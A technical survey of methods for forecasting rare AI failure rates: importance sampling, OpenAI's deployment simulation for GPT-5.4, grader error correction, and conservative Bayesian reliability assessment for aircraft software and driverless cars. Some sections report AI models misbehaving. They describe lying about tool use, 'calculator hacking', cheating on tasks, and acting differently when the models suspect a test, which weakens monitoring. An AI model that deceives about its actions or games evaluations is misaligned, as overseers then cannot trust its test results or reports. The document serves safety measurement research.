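Changes in use after release make the problem worse. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures but have very different worst cases. Adding two very dangerous queries in every 100,000 barely changes the distribution, but it can determine the worst case among 100,000 queries. If a developer can argue, from something other than the test, that high-scoring queries will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can allow for this change by forecasting for ten times as many queries.

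### Training the model to fit the forecast

No forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs from its behaviour on common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make such forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

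A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared prediction error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. To avoid this, the main method ignores any signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In the first experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attack prompts made up 0.32% of the set, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. Training the model simply to leak less cut the squared error by less than a factor of six.

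The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast using past errors, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

The first attempts on the toxic messages ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The factor of 3.2 is a better guide to what a developer could expect than the factor of 60, because these messages were real.

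The training needs a set of scored prompts as large as the simulated deployment, including some of the rare dangerous kind. A developer with such a set could also test the model on it directly, and the training can't prepare a model for a kind of input that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when someone needs forecasts repeatedly from small new tests. A model might also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password too late in its reply for the score to detect. In a check of 8,064 longer replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388, and the trained one in none.

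### Importance sampling

The forecasts above need per-query probabilities, which require many samples to measure when a harmful answer can take many forms. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the difference.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, let q(x) be its probability under the sampling distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

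probability of failure = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from q, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure the model can.

Suppose a model fails on a query once in 10,000 times and the sampling distribution produces failures half the time. In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight, 1/5,000. If 500 samples include about 250 failures, the estimated failure rate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Five hundred samples from the model itself would contain no failures 95% of the time, and it would take about five million to reach the same standard error.

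Actual savings are smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out queries with no harm in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest probabilities they report.

An estimate for one request may not apply to the same request in different words. In the same study, another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

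An interval around such an estimate covers only random sampling error for one exact wording of the prompt. It also assumes that the automatic judge labels every answer correctly. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will be estimated at about 2 in 10,000, however many samples the tester draws.

### When the sample lacks a form of failure

The interval can also be far too narrow if the sampling distribution rarely produces some kind of failure. In the example, suppose the model has a second kind of failure that also occurs once in 10,000 answers, but only once in 100,000 samples from q. The true failure probability is then 2 in 10,000. A batch of 500 samples misses the second kind 99.5% of the time, and the tester reports half the true value, with a standard error of 4.5% of the estimate. In the remaining cases, a single failure with a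 weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 2%, a hundred times too high. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many batches.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed both kinds of error. They estimated 41 failure rates for versions of the model Qwen3-8B that write short pieces of code, and compared the estimates with direct counts. For each estimate, they took 1,024 marked samples from a distribution in which insecure code was common. One method reweights those samples, and the other measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes at that point and extends that trend linearly back to the original model.

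The straight-line method was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases, down to rates of a few in 100,000. The next table shows four of the harder cases. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match, and the brackets give 95% intervals. The second column shows the share of failures in the direct count that used a program also found among the sampled failures.

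| Direct count, per 100,000 | Failures with a sampled program | Straight line | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.3 (0.75 to 2.3) | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 (0.38 to 2.4) | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| 390 | 90% | 5.0 (3.2 to 8.2) | 1.3 (0.85 to 2.1) |

In the first row, reweighting gives a rate nearly 80 times too low, and its interval is far from the true rate. In the last row, reweighting works, but the straight-line estimate is five times too high, probably because the trend is curved. Reichherzer and colleagues state that their intervals "cannot cover failure forms absent from a batch". A tester can't calculate the second column without the resource-intensive direct count, but can run both methods on the same samples and treat a large disagreement as a warning. This check is limited because both estimates can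 be far too low, as in the third row.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Testers can also use importance sampling to choose which inputs to test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to school maths problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate by direct sampling, with a standard error one-tenth of the rate, takes about ten million runs.

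The failures depended heavily on particular numbers. On one template about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues repeatedly shifted their sampling towards values that produced errors, then reweighted the results to recover the failure rate for evenly chosen problems.

In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling, but most savings were less than tenfold and some were close to nothing. A failure always meant that the majority vote among several answers to the same problem was wrong. The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the saving on that template disappeared because random slips, which no choice of inputs can target, made up a larger share of the failures.

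On one template, the three models' failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%, a difference too small to see in an ordinary accuracy score. Where a model made no errors in a million runs, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053%. That is higher than the rule of three would give, because they use 99% rather than 95% confidence. The million runs reused a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so they carry less information than a million fresh ones.

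Wrong labels are a smaller concern here because the correct answer to each problem is known. The 99% intervals account for sampling noise, and Kim and colleagues checked them against a reference value over 100 repetitions. But they report only the settings in which about 99% of the intervals contained that value, and a tester without the reference value couldn't select those settings. The intervals also don't cover problems outside the templates. Reweighting requires the probability of each input in deployment, which is easy to state for a template but very hard for the public's questions.

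### Reaching rare failures in stages

Other estimators approach a rare failure gradually. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every word from the original model. It pauses a batch of answers partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and divides the remaining effort among the groups. If a group with 1% of the total weight contains one partial answer, the method might make 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.02%, and continue them separately. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

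Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. Their variance formula accounts for the randomness in continuing and copying the answers. It applies to a single prompt and assumes that failures are scored correctly.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search over prompts in stages, using only the model's answers. They write a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, they might find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, then generate new prompts whose answers are at least that long and find the length that a tenth of those exceed. After four such stages, they reach answers so long that only one prompt in 10,000 produces them. They used this method to estimate the chance of extremely long answers for 12 models,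 including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 evaluations.

The method works only for failures that come in degrees, because the early stages need something to rank. It also draws its prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. Replaying real conversations gives much more realistic inputs, but they note that it loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare.

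## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates before the release of GPT-5.4

OpenAI replays real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checks the forecasts after release. It published this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on models in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose forecasts they finalized before seeing the outcomes.

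### How the simulation works

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
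5. After release, the same graders check the new model's replies to real users.

For GPT-5.4, the graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about tool use. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations, including roughly 200,000 with GPT-5.2, the previous model, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't describe those uses.

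OpenAI's researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before they released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production data. They therefore couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

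### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
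| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

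Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether the simulation beat that simple alternative on the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain. The average depends heavily on a few common categories, and the simulation's large success on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large error on made-up facts. One wrong number can also change the result considerably. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and the p-value was 0.20 before the team corrected this and another mistake.

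The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced extremist content on them. Only four of the 13 cases were for GPT-5.4, and the rest were retrospective.

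A forecast can correctly predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common but still get its rate wrong, because the direction of change comes from comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new. If the simulations make harassment look half as common as it is for both models, the comparison still gives the right direction, but the forecast rate is half the true rate.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit detects any kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. A new kind with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 conversations would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The evidence for the assumption is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit found the one new misbehaviour the team knew of, calculator hacking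 in GPT-5.1, but that misbehaviour was fairly common.

### Calculator hacking and the limits of sampling error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three cases in 200,000 replies. By the same convention, the distribution over the rate is Beta(3.5, 199997.5), with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 4.0 per 100,000, far below the outcome. If the simulated model had misbehaved at the realised rate, the simulation would have produced about 70 cases instead of three. The realised rate also has sampling error, but with about 250 cases in 700,000 replies, its 95% range is only about 31 to 40 per 100,000.

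The rest of the error is transfer error, the difference between the failure rate in the test setting and the rate in real use. Replaying more conversations reduces only the sampling error. For GPT-5.4, 95% ranges that allowed only for sampling error in the two samples would contain about 11 of the 20 realised rates, when they should contain about 19.

Williams and colleagues split the transfer error into two parts by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Any difference between its misbehaviour rate in these replays and its rate in real use must come from the simulation's software and tools. Any difference between its rate when replaying its own conversations and its rate when replaying GPT-5.2's comes from a change in what people ask or in the earlier replies in those conversations.

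The first source caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which OpenAI has since fixed. Nobody has yet shown that the fix removes the large errors from a new set of forecasts.

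Forecasting is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model change live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator could use the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

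In real use, the misbehaviour rate in the median category varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered the second and third weeks after release, so a forecast that was exactly right for those weeks could still be wrong for the following month.

### Using past errors to widen the range

A forecaster can estimate transfer error from earlier forecasts. Williams and colleagues list 18 such forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. The natural logarithm of the ratio of realised rate to forecast has a root mean square of 0.66, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. If future log errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.66, a 95% range runs from the forecast divided by 3.6 to the forecast times 3.6, because e^(1.96 × 0.66) ≈ 3.6.

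For GPT-5.4, this range contains 19 of the 20 realised rates, matching the intended 95%. The exception is calculator hacking, whose realised rate was above the range of about 0.5 to 6.2. The earlier errors include some sampling noise, but even adding the full noise from a count of three raises the top of the range only to about 9, which is still too low. The earlier errors in the list were all within a factor of about four, and none involved a tool.

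Conformal methods use a rank argument that does not assume a normal distribution. The upper bound is the new forecast multiplied by one of the largest past ratios of realised rate to forecast. A 95% bound needs at least 19 past forecasts, and there were only 18 before GPT-5.4. Adding the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 gives 38, and the 95% bound for a new forecast then uses the largest ratio, which is 21. The 90% bound uses the third largest ratio, which is only 3.8. A forecast of 1.7 would have a 90% bound of 6.5 and a 95% bound of about 35.

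Most of the difference between those bounds comes from one event. The argument also assumes that the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, although all 38 come from three releases and one software fault can affect many categories at once. Any such range is rough, but it reflects the uncertainty much better than a range based on sampling error alone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives similar information in words, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 and extreme errors roughly ten times larger. It also notes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

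### When the grader is wrong

All of these rates measure how often the graders flagged a reply, which may differ from how often the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a grader that catches 90% of these cases but also flags 0.1% of acceptable replies will flag 9 real cases and about 100 acceptable replies. The measured rate is then about 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate, even though the grader judges about 99.9% of replies correctly.

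If s is the share of real failures the grader catches, f is its false-alarm rate and p is the true failure rate, the measured rate is a = ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives the standard correction, known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (a − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives 10 per 100,000 again. But a tester knows s and f only from checking the grader on examples with known answers, and the estimate of p inherits their uncertainty. Its variance is approximately

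[a(1 − a)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m + p² s(1 − s)/k]/(s − f)²,

where N is the number of graded replies, m the number of acceptable replies used to measure f, and k the number of known failures used to measure s. With N = 200,000, m = 10,000 and k = 100, the standard error is about 36 per 100,000, more than three times the rate itself. Almost all of it comes from f, because 10,000 acceptable replies produce only about ten false alarms. Getting that part of the error down to 2 per 100,000 would take about three million acceptable replies.

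Having people check only the flagged replies takes much less work. In the example, the grader would flag about 218 of 200,000 replies, and about 18 of those would be real failures. If the reviewers make no mistakes and s, the share of real failures that the grader flags, is known to be 0.9, the estimated total is 18 / 0.9 = 20 failures. That is a rate of 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000.

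OpenAI's graders must have a far lower false-alarm rate than this on rare categories. The extremism grader flagged only 4.6 real replies per 100,000, so its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. But the measured rate doesn't show how many of the flagged replies were false alarms.

Using the same grader before and after release can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 in the simulation and 50 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast is too low by a factor of five. But if the grader adds 100 false alarms per 100,000 in both settings, the measured rates are 110 and 150, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of less than 1.4.

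Graders can also miss failures, especially when they must judge intent. OpenAI counts a made-up fact only if the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't true. If a newer model reveals less in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model makes up facts as often as before. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

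### Models that recognise a test

Transfer error also arises if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.2%. If the model never suspects a test in real use and otherwise behaves the same, the real rate will be 5%, which is 25 times the measured rate.

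Replaying real conversations should make the test harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being evaluated or that it was thinking about oversight in general.

| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
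|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than any of the traditional tests, many of which were easy to recognise as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this comparison, so the experiment doesn't test whether a newer model would notice that the earlier replies weren't its own.

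Newer models also appear more likely to suspect that they are being tested in conventional tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests the institute runs before models are released. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, in 96% of runs of one such test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did not necessarily conclude that it was, or act differently as a result.

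The effect on behaviour matters more for a failure rate, and cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hasn't estimated it for this model. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema points out that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

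The direction can differ between models and tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative and used a single task, but it suggests that tests could greatly understate Fable 5.2's cheating when it recognises them.

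OpenAI found that safety tests can also overstate how often models misbehave. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six misbehaved more often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A developer therefore can't correct a measured failure rate just by knowing how often the model suspected a test.

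### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots for simpler tasks. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

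*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside evaluator can use these past errors directly. For example, if a new OpenAI model misbehaved in 5 of 100,000 WildChat replies, a reasonable 95% range for its rate in real use would be about 0.5 to 55 per 100,000.

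That range would be too narrow for failures involving tools and long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors. Evaluators outside the company also can't see the model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and had a much larger effect on the category of concealed uncertainty.

It is unknown whether the same range applies to other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings closely matched. To check the rates as well as the ranking, the other developers would have to compare WildChat predictions with their own private data, as OpenAI did.

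## Failure-free testing of safety-critical software and driverless cars

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Aircraft controls have to meet much stricter limits. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a critical system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argue that testing can't show that complex software meets such a limit.

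### The limits of testing

Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate per hour, and an observer starts with a flat distribution over that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An even chance of running a billion hours without failing would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

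An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but only because the rest of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, someone who starts with a median forecast of b hours until the first failure will, after t₀ hours without failure, have a median forecast of b + t₀ more hours. A failure-free test of 1,000 hours can therefore justify a median of a million hours only for someone whose median was 999,000 hours before the test.

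In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell with each repair. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

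### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the death rate of driverless cars would fall to that level after about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. The last column below gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, assuming they are 20% safer.

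| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show that cars are safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered nearly the 275 million miles in the first row. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's figures of 271 million miles and 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But the 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. It also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same.

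Common events are much easier to measure than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

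### Why the prior dominates

Suppose a system completes 10,000 runs without a failure. The table shows how likely that result is under different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Probability of 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% |

The test almost rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it hardly distinguishes 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. The relative probability of those two lower rates still depends almost entirely on the prior, so someone who thought them equally likely before the test should still think them about equally likely afterwards.

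Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people who need a complete prior often pick a mathematically convenient one. This adds assumptions they can't justify, which can determine the result when there are few or no failures. The prior for the contrast agent had this problem.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, rather than a full prior distribution. Many priors are consistent with such a statement, so the method updates all of them on the test results and uses the most pessimistic result.

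The idea came partly from a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. Its software had to shut the reactor down safely, failing at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, so the assessors reviewed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that reasonable confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate. They worked out when such reasoning is valid.

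### Two worked examples

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts the 99% at the top of its range, exactly 1 in 100,000, and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next run is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0100099,

or about 1 in 100. This is a thousand times the rate that the assessor was 99% sure of. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so replacing 1 in 100,000 with 1 in a billion would barely change the answer. In general, if x is the doubt and y is the claimed bound, the worst case is x + y − xy, which can never be lower than the doubt. For the Sizewell reasoning to work without any testing, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

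Now suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the system never fails, and it completes n clean runs. The 99% belief predicts those runs with certainty. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all of the remaining 1% on a single failure rate z, which would produce the clean runs with probability (1 − z)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the expected failure probability on the next run is

0.01 × z(1 − z)ⁿ / [0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − z)ⁿ].

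A high z makes the clean runs almost impossible, so the test rules it out. A very low z survives the test but does little harm. The worst value is between the two. The denominator barely changes with z, and z(1 − z)ⁿ is largest at z = 1/(n + 1). For 10,000 runs, that is about 1 in 10,000, and (1 − z)ⁿ is about 0.368. The worst case is therefore

0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.368 / (0.99 + 0.00368) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷,

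or 3.7 in 10 million. Someone with a uniform prior would have a Beta(1, 10001) distribution after the same test, with a mean of 1 in 10,002. The next table applies the same method to both beliefs for tests of different lengths.

| Clean runs | Worst case if 99% sure the rate is below 1 in 100,000 | Worst case if 99% sure it never fails | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
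| 100 | 4.7 in 100,000 | 3.7 in 100,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 3.7 in a million | 1 in 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 in 100,000 | 3.7 in 10 million | 1 in 10,002 |

A hundred runs without a failure remove most of the effect of the 1% doubt, because they rule out a system that fails nearly every time. However, the answer in the second column can never fall below 1 in 100,000, because the worst prior puts no probability below that value.

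The conservative method gives a failure probability about 270 times lower than the uniform prior does because it includes a 99% belief that the system is perfect, for which the uniform prior has no equivalent. If the assessor were only 90% sure of perfection, the worst-case failure probability after 10,000 clean runs would be about ten times higher, at 3.9 in a million. At 10%, it would be 1.1 in 10,000, slightly higher than the uniform prior gives. The method is conservative only about beliefs the assessor leaves unstated, so its result can still be too low if the stated belief is too confident.

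The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being estimated, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each one. In the second example, the worst z is about 1 in 10,000 for the expected failure probability. For the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 runs, the worst z is about 0.7 in 10,000, and that chance is at most 0.25%.

### Driverless cars with a starting belief

Zhao and colleagues used the method to ask how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. In their example, the manufacturer aims for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p, and the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that it has succeeded. The worst prior puts 90% on ε and 10% just above p. After n clean miles, the odds that the car is safe enough are

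(0.9/0.1) × e^(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to raise the odds by a factor of 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is between these two.

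The 90% belief could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when the learned software fails. Engineers can check such a subsystem by conventional methods. Without such evidence, the shorter distance has little justification.

### After a failure

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to tests with failures. They calculate the lowest probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing, when the assessor has stated only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of several intervals.

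In one example, the goal is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. A uniform prior on the failure rate requires 4,602 failure-free demands first. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst-case prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's smooth shape within each interval.

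If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. These totals are calculated with the failure still counted, even if engineers have fixed its cause, on the assumption that the fix changed nothing. Earlier work had shown that this is more cautious than restarting the count.

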